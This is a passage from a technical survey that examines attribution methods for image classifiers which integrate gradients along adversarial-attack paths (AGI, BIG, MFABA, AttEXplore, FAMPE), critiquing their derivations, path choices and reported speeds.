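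The probability of "cat" actually fell by 0.60, from 0.95 to 0.35, so the scores miss 0.13 of the change. This happens because each step uses the gradient at its starting point, and the slope gets steeper along this path. The exact integral satisfies completeness, as Pan and colleagues say AGI does, but the algorithm only approximates that integral. The sum never includes the gradient at the adversarial example, so if the first step already produces class $j$, the only gradient used is the one at the input.

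The definition of AGI uses a path that follows the gradient of $P_j$, scaled to length 1. The algorithm instead uses the signs of the gradient, because an attack that follows the plain gradient may get stuck at a local maximum before it reaches the boundary. The resulting path is therefore the curve of steepest ascent only if one measures the length of a step by the largest change to any single pixel, rather than by the usual Euclidean distance.

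For ImageNet, Pan and colleagues set the step size to 0.05, sampled 20 false classes and allowed at most 20 steps for each. One explanation can therefore take 400 steps, each requiring two gradients. With the InceptionV3 classifier, each image took about 15 seconds on a GTX 1080 graphics card, though the researchers estimate that it would take less than a second if the attacks ran in parallel.

A single step of 0.05 can move an image far past the nearest boundary. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and if these range from 0 to 1, changing all of them by 0.05 moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 19. The adversarial examples that Wang and colleagues found for ResNet50 were only about 0.55 away on average. Pan and colleagues define a targeted adversarial example as the closest perturbed input that the model assigns to the target class, but their algorithm does not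 limit the distance or search for the closest such input.

### Choosing the false classes

A photograph of a koala in a tree best illustrates the pairwise view. When the attack's target class was "toilet tissue", the heatmap highlighted only the koala's body. When the target was "polecat", it also highlighted part of the tree trunk. Pan and colleagues suggest that the trunk helps the model distinguish the two animals because koalas live in trees and polecats don't.

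This reading is plausible, and an ordinary saliency map could not have produced the contrast, since its map for "koala" is the same whatever the alternative class. But the evidence is a single photograph, and attacks toward two different classes would follow different routes even if the trunk played no special part. One could test the reading by painting out the trunk and checking whether the koala's lead over "polecat" shrinks more than its lead over "toilet tissue", but the paper reports no such test.

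The rival class also has less influence on the scores than the pairwise question suggests. It determines the path, but AGI adds up only the gradients of $P_c$. If a third class gains most of the probability that "koala" loses over a few steps, those steps still count towards the explanation of "koala and not polecat".

ImageNet has 999 false classes for each picture, too many to attack one by one, so AGI samples them. Pan and colleagues argue that the contrasts overlap, because whatever separates a Labrador from a cat probably also separates a shepherd dog from a cat. Their example heatmaps became clearer as the sample grew from 1 class to 10 and changed little after that. The average insertion score for InceptionV3 followed the same pattern, rising by about 0.014 per extra class up to 10 and by about 0.003 from there to 20.

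The levelling-off shows that 20 classes are enough for a stable average score, but not that two random samples would give the same heatmap for the same picture. The sample will also usually omit the comparison people care about most. If a model labels a dog "Labrador" and its second-ranked class is "golden retriever", a random sample of 20 includes "golden retriever" only 2% of the time. Pan and colleagues mention that choosing classes by meaning might reduce the number needed. It might also give a more useful explanation, because most random contrasts are with things nobody would confuse with the object.

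### From pairs of classes back to one

Pan and colleagues still want the total to explain the original classification. They therefore connect the sum over all false classes to IG:

$$\sum_{j \neq c} \mathrm{AGI}_j \sim -\mathrm{IG}$$

They assume this relation without proving it. They reason that explaining how the model discriminates between $c$ and every other class should amount to explaining why it chose $c$. The gradient identity that inspired the assumption compares gradients at a single point, whereas AGI follows a different path to a different end point for each class.

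By completeness, the two sides cannot be equal. Suppose $P_c$ is 0.9 at the input and 0.4 at the end of each attack. Each $\mathrm{AGI}_j$ then adds up to 0.5, and all 999 of them add up to about 500. IG from a black image with $P_c$ near zero adds up to about 0.9. Both totals are positive, so the minus sign doesn't fit the definitions either. A constant factor would not change a heatmap, but the argument doesn't show that the two methods' pixel scores are proportional.

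A further problem is that AGI weights the classes differently from the identity in the previous section. The softmax gradient contains the class's probability as a factor, so a class with a probability of one in a million contributes almost nothing to the identity at the input, and the few likely competitors account for nearly all of $\nabla P_c$. AGI gives every sampled class a full path. An attack that changes the prediction from "koala" to "toilet tissue" lowers the probability of "koala" about as much as one that changes it to the closest competitor, so the two have similar weight in the sum. AGI's total is therefore better understood as an average over contrasts than as another way of computing IG.

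### The feature-space argument

Pan and colleagues chose the attack's route instead of keeping the straight line and changing only its starting point, as BIG does. They based this choice on an argument about the features in the network's penultimate layer, the last before the class scores.

Pan and colleagues start from the fact that a straight line is the shortest route between two images in pixel space. They prefer short routes because a detour might bring in information about other classes. But the model bases its decision on its learned features $\phi(x)$, so they argue that the route should be shortest in feature space. Apart from a constant, the class scores are linear in the features, $f_j = w_j^\top \phi(x)$. The gradient of $f_j$ with respect to the features is therefore $w_j$ everywhere, and steepest ascent in feature space follows a straight line. Backpropagation converts this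 gradient into a gradient for the pixels. They conclude that following the pixel gradient traces the curve in pixel space that corresponds to the straight line in feature space.

The conclusion does not follow. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the features, the matrix that says how much each feature changes when each pixel changes. The chain rule gives $J^\top w_j$ as the pixel gradient. A small step of size $\eta$ along it changes the features by

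$$\Delta\phi \approx J\,\Delta x = \eta\, J J^\top w_j$$

The features move along $w_j$ only if the matrix $J J^\top$ leaves the direction of $w_j$ unchanged. In general, the matrix changes that direction by stretching the movement towards the features that respond most strongly to pixels.

A two-feature example shows the size of the effect. Let $\phi_1 = 3x_1$, $\phi_2 = x_2$ and $w_j = (1, 1)$. The pixel gradient is $(3, 1)$, and a step along it moves the features in the direction $(9, 1)$, 39 degrees from $w_j$. A signed step, as in AGI's algorithm, changes both pixels by the same amount and moves the features in the direction $(3, 1)$, 27 degrees from $w_j$.

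The path in this example points the wrong way, but it is straight because $J$ is constant. In a ReLU network, $J$ is constant inside each polytope, so a path that follows the gradient of $f_j$ is straight in both pixel space and feature space while it stays in one polytope. The same is true of any straight line between two images in the same polytope. $J$ changes when a path crosses into another polytope, and then both the gradient path and a straight line in pixel space generally bend in feature space. AGI's route therefore has no guaranteed advantage over BIG's in either case.

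The softmax adds another complication, because the gradient identity requires probabilities while the feature-space argument uses raw scores. The gradient of $P_j$ with respect to the features is $P_j(w_j - \sum_k P_k w_k)$. With more than two classes, its direction generally changes as the probabilities change, so even steepest ascent directly in feature space would curve. Pan and colleagues remark that linearity is not required, since one can use steepest descent without it, but the resulting path then need not be straight.

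To move the features along $w_j$, an attack would have to solve $J\,\Delta x = \eta\, w_j$ for $\Delta x$ at every step. This takes more computation than a backward pass, and there may be no solution, because some combinations of features may not be reachable by changing pixels. The invertible networks in the previous section avoid this problem because they can map any point on a line in feature space back to an image.

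Other methods address the choice of path more directly. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) uses the Jacobian of the explained model to define distances between inputs, then integrates along the shortest paths under that distance. These paths are hard to find, so the paper approximates them with a nearest-neighbour method for small models and an optimisation method for larger ones. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) integrates along the shortest path in the internal space of a generative model, which keeps the intermediate images more realistic.

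*IG2* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) is the method most similar to AGI. It picks a reference image from another class and changes the input step by step to bring its penultimate-layer features closer to those of the reference. It then adds up the predicted class's gradients along that route. The steps follow a pixel gradient here too, so the route need not be straight in feature space. However, Zhuo and Ge only require the distance between the features to shrink, and each step aims to shrink it.

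### Straight or curved paths

Besides making the feature-space argument, Pan and colleagues supported AGI's curved path by comparing heatmaps. They described IG's heatmaps as sparse, meaning that the high scores were scattered across the picture instead of concentrated on the object. The black baseline was probably one cause. In a photograph of an Indian elephant, for example, IG failed to highlight the shaded body, while AGI highlighted it. To test whether the path also mattered, they kept AGI's adversarial examples but replaced the attack's route with a straight line to the input, and the heatmaps became sparser.

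This comparison is well designed because it changes the path and keeps the end points. Its weakness is that it measures how concentrated the heatmaps are, and a more concentrated heatmap isn't necessarily more faithful, since a model may rely on scattered pixels. The display settings also affect how the maps look. Pan and colleagues raised every score below the 80th percentile to that level and capped those above the 99th, so each picture shows only where the top fifth of the scores lie.

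The difference also has a simpler explanation than distance in feature space. On a straight line, each pixel's average gradient is multiplied by its net change, $x_i - x'_i$. An attack with signed steps may raise a pixel by 0.05 and lower it again on the next step. The pixel's net change is then zero, so its straight-line score is zero too, whereas AGI counts both steps. Neighbouring pixels can differ in how often their signs flip, which would speckle the straight-line heatmap even if both paths passed through equally relevant regions.

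Zhuo and Ge object to straight lines for a different reason. A line from a distant baseline often crosses a region where the output hardly changes. The gradients there mostly point in directions unrelated to the path, so they add noise to the attribution without explaining any change in the output. Zhuo and Ge's route lowers the prediction quickly, and less of it lies in such regions. The objection applies most clearly to long lines, such as those from a black image. BIG's lines are much shorter and start at a boundary.

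Wang and colleagues defend the straight line and criticise AGI's route. They describe the trajectory of a PGD search as "extremely non-linear" and note that PGD alone need not end near the closest boundary. Their measurements support the second point to varying degrees. Adding the Carlini-Wagner attack hardly shortened the average distance on the standard ImageNet model but cut it sharply on the standard CIFAR-10 model. On four models trained to resist attacks, three for ImageNet and one for CIFAR-10, it shortened the distance by between 9% and 18%. These figures probably understate the problem for AGI, because they come from a PGD search that limits distance and AGI's algorithm has no such limit.

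Whether the end point should be close depends on the question. Wang and colleagues want to describe the boundaries around the input, so a distant end point is a defect. Pan and colleagues want to contrast the input with a chosen class, whose region may be far away. If it is, the end point has to be distant too, but placing it farther away than necessary still brings in gradients from places that have little to do with this input.

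On 1,500 ImageNet images, Wang and colleagues found that 54% of BIG's positive attribution fell inside the box around the labelled object, compared with 48% for AGI and 50% for IG. They take such results as support for the linear path. But BIG and AGI differ in much more than the path. BIG looks for the nearest boundary, uses raw class scores and runs one integration, while AGI targets many classes with large signed steps. Any of these differences could account for the gap between BIG and AGI.

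The use of many classes could equally account for AGI's successes. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, attributes AGI's improvement over IG to its multiple paths rather than their shape. The gains from sampling more classes fit this view, since this adds paths without changing how each one curves. Straight lines from twenty adversarial examples might do as well as twenty curved paths if the comparison used a measure other than how sparse the attributions look.

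The research group behind AGI later moved away from paths. Pan lists as a weakness that different integration paths give different explanations, and refers to a "chaos effect" in which a slightly different starting point leads an attack along a completely different route. AGI's algorithm starts at the input, without the random start that PGD often uses, so repeating it for the same input and classes gives the same result. However, the effect could give two nearly identical photographs quite different heatmaps.

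Li, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions*, add that neither IG nor AGI can guarantee that its path is the best one. Their method instead looks for points a small distance from the input where the predicted class is less likely. It multiplies the gradient at each point by the displacement back to the input and sums the results. With only one such point, it scored slightly to moderately better than AGI on insertion and deletion for all three networks they tested. If those scores are a fair guide, AGI's heatmaps depend little on the particular curve the attack follows.

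## Methods built on untargeted and transferable attacks

BIG runs a long search for the nearest boundary, and AGI runs a separate attack for each of 20 target classes, so both are slow. Three later methods still collect gradients on the way to an adversarial example, but their attacks have no target class. MFABA uses one short attack and sums its gradients more accurately. AttEXplore takes the gradients at randomly altered copies of the image, because the exact position of a boundary may be specific to one model. FAMPE refines AttEXplore by altering coarse and fine detail separately.

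### MFABA: one short attack

A targeted attack can pass through regions that have little to do with the input's own boundary. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MFABA*, describe an image with label A whose neighbouring class is B, while C lies closer to B than to A. An attack aimed at C may cross into B and continue, collecting gradients that no longer concern the boundary of A. Their method, More Faithful and Accelerated Boundary-based Attribution, increases the loss for the current label and stops as soon as the label changes to any other class.

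MFABA uses an untargeted attack, so the analyst can't choose the class where the path ends. Pan and colleagues decided against an untargeted attack for this reason. MFABA's heatmap explains why the model predicted A rather than whichever class the attack reached, and users have to look up the label at the end of the path to know which class that was.

The procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point and store it.
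2. Take a step that increases the loss.
3. Stop if the label has changed or the number of steps has reached a maximum. Otherwise, repeat from step 1.
4. Compute the gradient at the final point. For each step of the path, multiply each pixel's change by the average of its gradients at the two ends of the step, and add up the results.

The averaging in step 4 comes from a Taylor expansion. Let $g_j$ be the gradient of the loss at the point $x_j$ and let $\Delta_j = x_{j+1} - x_j$ be the next step. AGI's sum is a first-order approximation, to which Zhu and colleagues add the second-order term:

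$$L(x_{j+1}) \approx L(x_j) + g_j^\top \Delta_j + \tfrac12\, \Delta_j^\top H_j \Delta_j$$

Here $H_j$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels it has more than 22 billion entries, far too many to compute at every step. But the Hessian describes how the gradient changes from place to place, so $H_j \Delta_j \approx g_{j+1} - g_j$, and the attack has to compute both of these gradients anyway. Substituting the difference gives

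$$L(x_{j+1}) - L(x_j) \approx \tfrac12\,(g_j + g_{j+1})^\top \Delta_j$$

This is the trapezoid rule, which approximates an integral by averaging the values at the two ends of each interval. The second-order expansion therefore needs only one extra gradient, at the adversarial example, and no second derivatives.

In the cat and dog model from the previous section, AGI's three steps gave ears a total of 0.47, although the probability of "cat" fell by 0.60. On the same path, the trapezoid rule gives 0.10, 0.21 and 0.27, a total of 0.58. It removes most of the shortfall because it also uses the gradient at the end of each step, where the slope is steeper.

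Zhu and colleagues found similar improvements in real networks when they compared the sum of the scores with the actual change in output. On CIFAR-100, the error fell from 10.2% with the first-order sum to 4.2% with the trapezoid rule, and on ImageNet it fell from 2.1% to 1.2%. They report a much larger fall on CIFAR-10, from 26% to 1.2%, but the trapezoid errors for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet match to every printed digit, so one of them may be a copying error. The results show that MFABA approximates the integral along its path well, but they don't show that the path is a good one, which the "more faithful" in its name would require.

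MFABA has two versions, which differ in how the attack moves:

$$\text{smooth: } \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g) \qquad\qquad \text{sharp: } \eta\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

Smooth steps are the signed steps that PGD and AGI use. Sharp steps change each pixel in proportion to its gradient, so the pixels with the largest gradients change the most.

The two kinds of step also differ greatly in length. Zhu and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.01 and allowed at most 50 steps. With this $\eta$, a smooth step moves a 224 by 224 image a Euclidean distance of 3.9, whereas a sharp step moves it 0.01. Fifty sharp steps cover at most 0.5, less than the average distance of about 0.55 at which Wang and colleagues found adversarial examples for ResNet50. If both versions used the same $\eta$ on pixel values between 0 and 1, the sharp version would often have stopped before the label changed. The smooth version, like AGI, can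 overshoot the nearest boundary in a single step.

### Softmax outputs and "non-aggressive" points

Like AGI, MFABA uses softmax outputs. Zhu and colleagues cite the problem described earlier for BIG as the reason. The raw score of the predicted class can rise on the way to the boundary, which makes its attributions add up to a negative number. In their example, the raw score rises from 0.55 to 0.60 but the softmax probability falls from 0.356 to 0.338, so attributions of the probability add up to a positive number.

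With a softmax output, an attack can change the predicted class even while the original class's probability rises, provided that the probabilities of other classes fall enough. MFABA mostly avoids this case because its attack is aimed directly at lowering the probability of the original label.

The derivation uses the loss, which Zhu and colleagues treat as equivalent to the probability. The loss is $-\log P_c$, so its gradient equals the gradient of the probability times $-1/P_c$. This factor leaves the ratios between pixels unchanged at any single point, but not in a sum along a path, because its magnitude grows as the attack proceeds, from about 1.05 when the probability is 0.95 to 2.9 when it is 0.35. Attributing the loss therefore gives gradients near the end of the path almost three times the relative weight that attributing the probability would, which makes a pixel that matters mainly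 near the boundary look more important.

Zhu and colleagues also criticise BIG for integrating along a straight line from the input to an adversarial example. They call a point "aggressive" if it is within a set distance of the input and has a higher loss than the input, and "non-aggressive" otherwise. The model may be more confident of the original label at some points on the line than at the input. These points are non-aggressive, and Zhu and colleagues argue that including them distorts the result. As evidence, they show heatmaps that look cleaner without such points.

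A better argument for removing the non-aggressive points, which the paper does not make, is that doing so can preserve completeness for attributions of the loss. If the points are non-aggressive because of their loss, each stretch of them begins and ends where the loss equals the loss at the input. The loss has no net change over the stretch, so the scores from it add up to zero. Removing the stretch does change how the total is divided among the pixels. It is hard to say whether the new division is more faithful, even if the heatmap is cleaner, because a stretch where the model becomes more confident also contains information about what it responds to.

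Two variants of MFABA approximate BIG without computing any new gradients. They assign each point of the attack a position on the straight line, based either on the distance travelled so far or on a projection onto the line, and then use the stored gradients as if they had been computed at those positions. The resulting heatmaps resemble BIG's but have less noise. Because the gradients actually come from points off the line, the variants are not guaranteed to match the true integral.

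### AttEXplore: gradients at altered images

MFABA crosses the first boundary it meets and treats that boundary's location as reliable. In *AttEXplore*, much the same group (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) doubts that it is. Most training images lie far from the boundaries, so the data do little to determine the boundaries' exact locations. An attack that only just crosses a boundary may have found a local irregularity that another model trained on the same data would not share.

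Zhu and colleagues turned to transferable attacks as a remedy. Attackers who can't compute the gradients of the model they want to fool often attack a substitute model and hope that the resulting adversarial example also fools the target. If it does, the example is called transferable. Ordinary attacks tend to exploit peculiarities of the substitute, so researchers have developed versions that avoid this, often by randomly altering the image before computing each gradient. Zhu and colleagues reason that an example that crosses the boundaries of many models shows more accurately where the boundary should be.

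AttEXplore borrows its alterations from the Spectrum Simulation Attack, which Long and colleagues introduced in 2022. It uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which expresses an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and high frequencies carry edges and texture. For each copy, AttEXplore adds faint noise $n_i$ to the image, multiplies the strength of every wave pattern by a random number from $m_i$, and converts the result back into an image:

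$$\tilde x_i = \mathrm{IDCT}\big(\mathrm{DCT}(x^t + n_i)\odot m_i\big)$$

The random numbers average 1, and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. AttEXplore then averages the gradients of the loss at $N$ such copies and uses the average both to move the image and to score the pixels:

$$g^t = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla L(\tilde x_i), \qquad \Delta x^t = \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g^t), \qquad A = \sum_t \Delta x^t \odot g^t$$

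The standard setting is 20 copies and 10 steps, so one explanation takes 200 gradients.

The printed settings leave it somewhat unclear how strong the alterations are. In the paper's formula, the multipliers come from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma$, which is set to 16. With these values, nearly half of the multipliers would be negative, and the copies would be unrecognisable. The paper also lists a "mask control parameter" of 0.5 that its equations never use. The attack by Long and colleagues uses a similar parameter to limit the multipliers to between 0.5 and 1.5, so the paper's code probably uses the same range.

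Unlike MFABA's procedure, AttEXplore's equations contain no rule for stopping when the label changes. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* argues that extra steps make the adversarial example more likely to fool other models. These steps also carry the path further from the input and add gradients from beyond the decision boundary.

### Do altered images stand in for altered models?

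AttEXplore changes the input and leaves the model fixed. Zhu and colleagues claim that changing the input amounts to changing the model, and they support this with a linear model. With weights $(1, 2)$ and input $(3, 4)$, the output is 11. Setting either the first input value or the first weight to zero reduces it to 8. They conclude that exploring inputs is "to some extent consistent" with exploring weights.

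The claim holds for more than linear models, though only for a network's first layer. The spectral alteration is a linear map $T$ of the image, and the first layer multiplies whatever it receives by a weight matrix $W_1$. Since $W_1(Tx) = (W_1T)x$,

$$f(Tx;\, W_1, W_2, \dots) = f(x;\, W_1T, W_2, \dots)$$

Adding noise to an image is equivalent to changing the constant terms in the network's first layer. The output for the altered image is therefore exactly what a network with those changed terms would output for the original image.

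Changing the input can't always reproduce a change to the weights of a later layer. In the network $f(x) = v\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$ with both weights equal to 1, halving $w$ has the same effect as halving $x$. But changing $v$ to −1 makes the output negative for any positive $x$, and no input to the original network gives a negative output. Two separately trained networks differ in all their layers, so altering the image can reproduce only a small part of the possible differences between them.

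Even the altered first layers are unlike anything training produces. The filters in ResNet50's first layer cover 7 by 7 pixels. Randomising the spectrum mixes information from across the whole image, so the equivalent first layer would need filters as large as the image.

More seriously, attribution depends on gradients, but the equivalence covers only outputs. In the linear example, both changes give an output of 8. The model with the altered weight has the gradient $(0, 2)$, but the original model still has the gradient $(1, 2)$ at the altered input because its weights haven't changed. By the chain rule, the altered model's gradient is the original model's gradient at the altered image multiplied by $T^\top$. AttEXplore's formula differentiates with respect to the altered image and omits this factor. It therefore averages the original model's gradients over altered images, much as SmoothGrad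 does, rather than the gradients of a collection of models.

A direct test would be to train several copies of a network from different random starting points and average their gradients at the unaltered image. If the premise is right, this average should resemble AttEXplore's average for a single network. Zhu and colleagues do not report such a comparison. They do report that replacing the alterations with plain PGD lowered the insertion score for Inception-v3 from 0.46 to 0.40, but the alterations could improve the score just by smoothing out noisy gradients, without exploring other models.

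Even if the premise held completely, the method would describe what many possible models have in common, whereas the user asked about one. Zhu and colleagues themselves say that attribution should explain a model's behaviour under its current parameters. If a model has an odd boundary close to an input, a faithful explanation should reveal it, particularly to someone debugging the model. An average over many boundaries might be more useful to someone who wants to know what in the picture identifies the object, but that question is as much about the data as about the model.

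The method is also motivated partly by how researchers test attributions. An insertion test shows the model an image with most of its pixels missing. Zhu and colleagues observe that many parameters are then inactive, which in effect shifts the decision boundary, and they want attributions that remain valid under such shifts. This aim is reasonable if the test measures the right thing, but it builds some of the test's conditions into the method.

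### AttEXplore++ and other variants

If transferability improves explanations, attacks that transfer better should give better explanations. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* tested nine attacks within the AttEXplore procedure. Some add momentum, so each step continues partly in the direction of earlier ones. Others resize, shift or rescale the image before computing the gradient. AttEXplore++ is the AttEXplore procedure with the best of these attacks for each model.

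The attacks GRA and MIG (Momentum Integrated Gradients) did best. GRA corrects the gradient at the current point using gradients at noisy points nearby. MIG, from Ma's *Transferable Adversarial Attack for Both Vision Transformers and Convolutional Networks* (2023), replaces the gradient with an IG attribution. The paper on AttEXplore++ uses MIG for Inception-v3 and the transformer ViT-B/16, and GRA for ResNet-50, VGG16 and the transformer MaxViT-T, though the scores it reports for VGG16 match those of MIG.

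The success of MIG is hard to reconcile with the idea behind these methods. The same paper argues that adversarial examples remove the ambiguity of choosing a baseline, but IG requires a baseline, so any version that uses MIG depends on that choice at every step of the attack. MIG also rescales each attribution and adds in those from earlier steps. AttEXplore++ then no longer multiplies each step by the gradient of the loss, so the scores need not add up to the change in loss.

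The evidence that transferability itself matters is mixed. GRA and MIG clearly beat plain PGD on most of the five models, but SIA, another recent attack designed for transferability, scored below PGD on all of them. The paper does not measure how often the examples fooled other models, so it cannot relate transferability to the quality of the explanations. The gains may instead come from other features of GRA and MIG, such as averaging over several gradients.

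"Improving attribution through transferable adversarial attacks", a 2026 article in *Pattern Recognition*, appears to be the published version of this work. It has the same six authors plus a seventh.

*Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* describes two related methods that the group also produced in 2024. Iterative Search Attribution uses scaling factors to gradually increase the weight of important features over the iterations. Local Attribution combines attacks with a search of the space close to the input to avoid intermediate points that contribute nothing useful.

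### FAMPE: separate weights for coarse and fine detail

AttEXplore alters all frequencies in the same way. Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer*, suspected that this loses information carried by fine detail. Their method, FAMPE, keeps AttEXplore's attack and its scoring formula but splits the spectrum into a low and a high band:

$$\tilde x_i = \mathrm{IFFT}\Big(\mathrm{FFT}(x^t + n_i)\odot\big[\alpha\, M_{\text{low}}\odot m_i + (1-\alpha)\, M_{\text{high}}\odot m_i'\big]\Big)$$

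The fast Fourier transform (FFT) replaces the cosine transform. The masks $M_{\text{low}}$ and $M_{\text{high}}$ select the two bands, with a gradual transition. Each band has its own random multipliers. The weight $\alpha$ ranges from 0 to 1.

In FAMPE, the parameter $\alpha$, which Yavari and colleagues call a noise scaling factor, also scales the low-frequency part of the image. The random multipliers average 1, so multiplying them by $\alpha$ multiplies that part by $\alpha$ on average. At $\alpha = 1$ the high-frequency part disappears and the model receives only a randomised version of the broad shapes, while at $\alpha = 0$ it receives only randomised edges and texture. FAMPE therefore filters the image as well as randomising it, and attributions computed with different values of $\alpha$ explain the model's response to quite different kinds of image.

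The border between the bands depends on the picture. The energy of a frequency is the square of its strength in the spectrum, and FAMPE looks for the smallest radius around the centre of the spectrum that contains 90% of the total:

$$c = \min\Big\{r : \sum_{0<\rho\le r}|F|^2 \;\ge\; 0.9 \sum_{\rho>0}|F|^2\Big\}$$

Here $F$ is the spectrum and $\rho$ is the distance from its centre. The sums exclude the centre, which represents the image's average brightness. A strawberry photograph with large even areas has a small cutoff, while a photograph of a ruddy turnstone, a bird with detailed plumage, has a large one. The user doesn't have to set the cutoff by hand, although the 90% figure is still a choice.

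No comparable formula exists for $\alpha$. Across 1,000 images on MaxViT-T, Yavari and colleagues found almost no relation between the best $\alpha$ and the cutoff, which measures how much fine detail an image contains. A small cutoff and a low best $\alpha$ occurred together in 410 images, compared with the 429 expected by chance. FAMPE therefore has to find a good $\alpha$ by trying different values.

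In the first version of the paper, Yavari and colleagues produced a complete heatmap for each of eleven values of $\alpha$, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and recorded the best insertion score and the best deletion score for each image. The two scores could come from different values of $\alpha$, in which case no single heatmap had both. The approach would also take 2,200 gradients per image, plus the computation needed for the scores.

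The 2026 revision replaces the full runs with a short trial. FAMPE makes a rough heatmap for each of the eleven values of $\alpha$ using ten gradients, scores it with a shortened insertion test, and does one full run with the best-scoring value. A user could follow this procedure, but it still selects $\alpha$ with the same type of test that is then used to compare FAMPE with other methods. Yavari and colleagues acknowledge the problem and advise checking the result against an independent measure. Their default is now a single value for each network, from 0.1 for MaxViT-T to 0.8 for VGG-16 and ViT-B/16.

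The revised version also includes a control in which $\alpha$ is 1 and the low band covers the whole spectrum, so FAMPE should behave like AttEXplore. In this setting, its scores were within 0.0026 of AttEXplore's on all five networks. Differences between the two methods in these experiments therefore come from how FAMPE treats the bands, not from other details of the code. Comparisons between BIG and AGI have lacked such a control.

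Yavari and colleagues are also more careful than their predecessors about the axioms. Zhu and colleagues derive the total of AttEXplore's attributions from gradients at the points along the path, although the method uses gradients averaged over altered copies. The revised FAMPE paper claims only approximate completeness, and only when the steps are small and the averaged gradient is close to the gradient at the point itself. It adds that this result does not establish sensitivity, because sensitivity concerns a change in a single feature and the two ends of an attack usually differ in many. The same objection applies to MFABA, whose proof of sensitivity also relies on the total. Implementation invariance holds for FAMPE only if both networks receive the same random draws.

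### Gradients and running time

The most comparable measure of computation is the number of backward passes, each of which yields one gradient. Zhu and colleagues found that MFABA typically needs 3 to 10 steps, or 4 to 11 gradients including the one at the end. Both *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* and the first version of the FAMPE paper wrongly describe MFABA as computationally demanding because of higher-order derivatives, which it does not compute.

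Running times vary much more between papers. The last three columns of the table give speeds in images per second.

| Method | Backward passes per image | Zhu and colleagues (MFABA), ResNet-50 | Zhu and colleagues (AttEXplore) | Yavari and colleagues, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 20 to 300 | 6.8 | 19.7 | |
| BIG | As for IG, plus the boundary search | 0.37 | 3.4 | |
| AGI | Up to 800 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
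| MFABA | 4 to 11 | 51.6 | | |
| AttEXplore | 200 | | 47.3 | 3.4 |
| FAMPE, fixed $\alpha$ | 200 | | | 3.3 |
| FAMPE, $\alpha$ chosen per image | 310 | | | 1.2 |

AGI needs at most 800 passes, and fewer when attacks succeed early. Choosing $\alpha$ for each image adds 110 backward passes to FAMPE. It also raises the number of forward passes from 200 to 431, because scoring the rough heatmaps requires running the model on partly filled-in images.

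The headline claim that MFABA is 101 times faster than the state of the art comes from a comparison with BIG on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, MFABA was 139 times faster than BIG and 181 times faster than AGI. Across all the tests, it was only about four to eight times faster than IG. These ratios compare how many images each method can process per second on a graphics card when it handles as many as possible at once. MFABA uses less memory, so more images fit on the card. This increases its lead beyond what the difference in gradient counts would give, but not when explaining a single image.

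BIG is slow mostly because it has to search for an adversarial example. Once it has one, it does the same calculation as IG, yet IG was about 18 times faster with ResNet-50 in these tests. If both methods used the same number of points on the line, the search took roughly 95% of BIG's time. A quicker, less thorough search would remove much of the speed difference between BIG and MFABA, but it would end farther from the nearest boundary.

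The reported speeds differ most for AttEXplore. In its own paper it was 54 times faster than AGI, but Yavari and colleagues found it only 3.7 times faster, which is close to what the backward passes suggest, since AGI uses four times as many. AGI took about 1.1 seconds per image in both papers, which used graphics cards of the same generation, but AttEXplore took 0.02 seconds in its own paper and 0.29 in the other.

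At 200 gradients per image, the faster figure works out to about 9,500 gradients per second, compared with about 700 for AGI on the same card. Yavari and colleagues' times work out to about 700 for both methods. The higher rate most likely comes from parallel processing, because a card can process the 20 altered copies of an image together, and several images at once if memory allows. AGI's attacks on different classes could also run in parallel, as Pan and colleagues pointed out, so a comparison that parallelizes only one method mostly measures differences in implementation. The choice of network also affects the times, and the AttEXplore paper does not specify which one it used for its speed test.

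AttEXplore could work almost as well with much less computation than its standard setting uses. With one altered copy per step instead of 20, it needs 10 gradients, about as many as MFABA, and its insertion score on Inception-v3 drops only from 0.464 to 0.454.

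## How these attributions relate to plain gradients

In Integrated Gradients, the analyst picks the baseline, and the straight path from it to the input doesn't depend on the model. In the attack-based methods, the model's gradient determines each step, and the method then multiplies that step by a gradient again. The two gradients usually agree in sign, so under the published formulas most features get a score close to an absolute gradient. A heatmap from these methods therefore mainly shows the size of the gradient for each feature, not its sign.

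### From signed steps to absolute gradients

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of explanation methods, writes IG as a loop. At each point on the path, the loop multiplies the gradient by the step to the next point, feature by feature, and adds the products to a running total $R$:

$$R \leftarrow R + \nabla f(x^{(n)}) \odot \big(x^{(n+1)} - x^{(n)}\big)$$

AGI, MFABA, AttEXplore and FAMPE run a similar loop but take the steps from an attack. An attack with signed steps moves feature $i$ by $\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$. If the same gradient $g$ then supplies the credit, the feature gets

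$$\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\cdot g_i = \eta\,|g_i|$$

A pixel with a gradient of −0.4 moves by $-\eta$ and one with a gradient of 0.4 moves by $\eta$, so both get a credit of $0.4\eta$.

AttEXplore fits this case exactly, because Zhu and colleagues use one averaged gradient $g^t$ for both the step and the credit:

$$A_i = \eta \sum_t |g_i^t|$$

AttEXplore is therefore a sum of absolute saliency maps for the loss, taken at points along the attack and averaged over altered copies of the image. No pixel can have a negative score, whatever the network. The same is true of FAMPE, which differs only in how it alters the copies.

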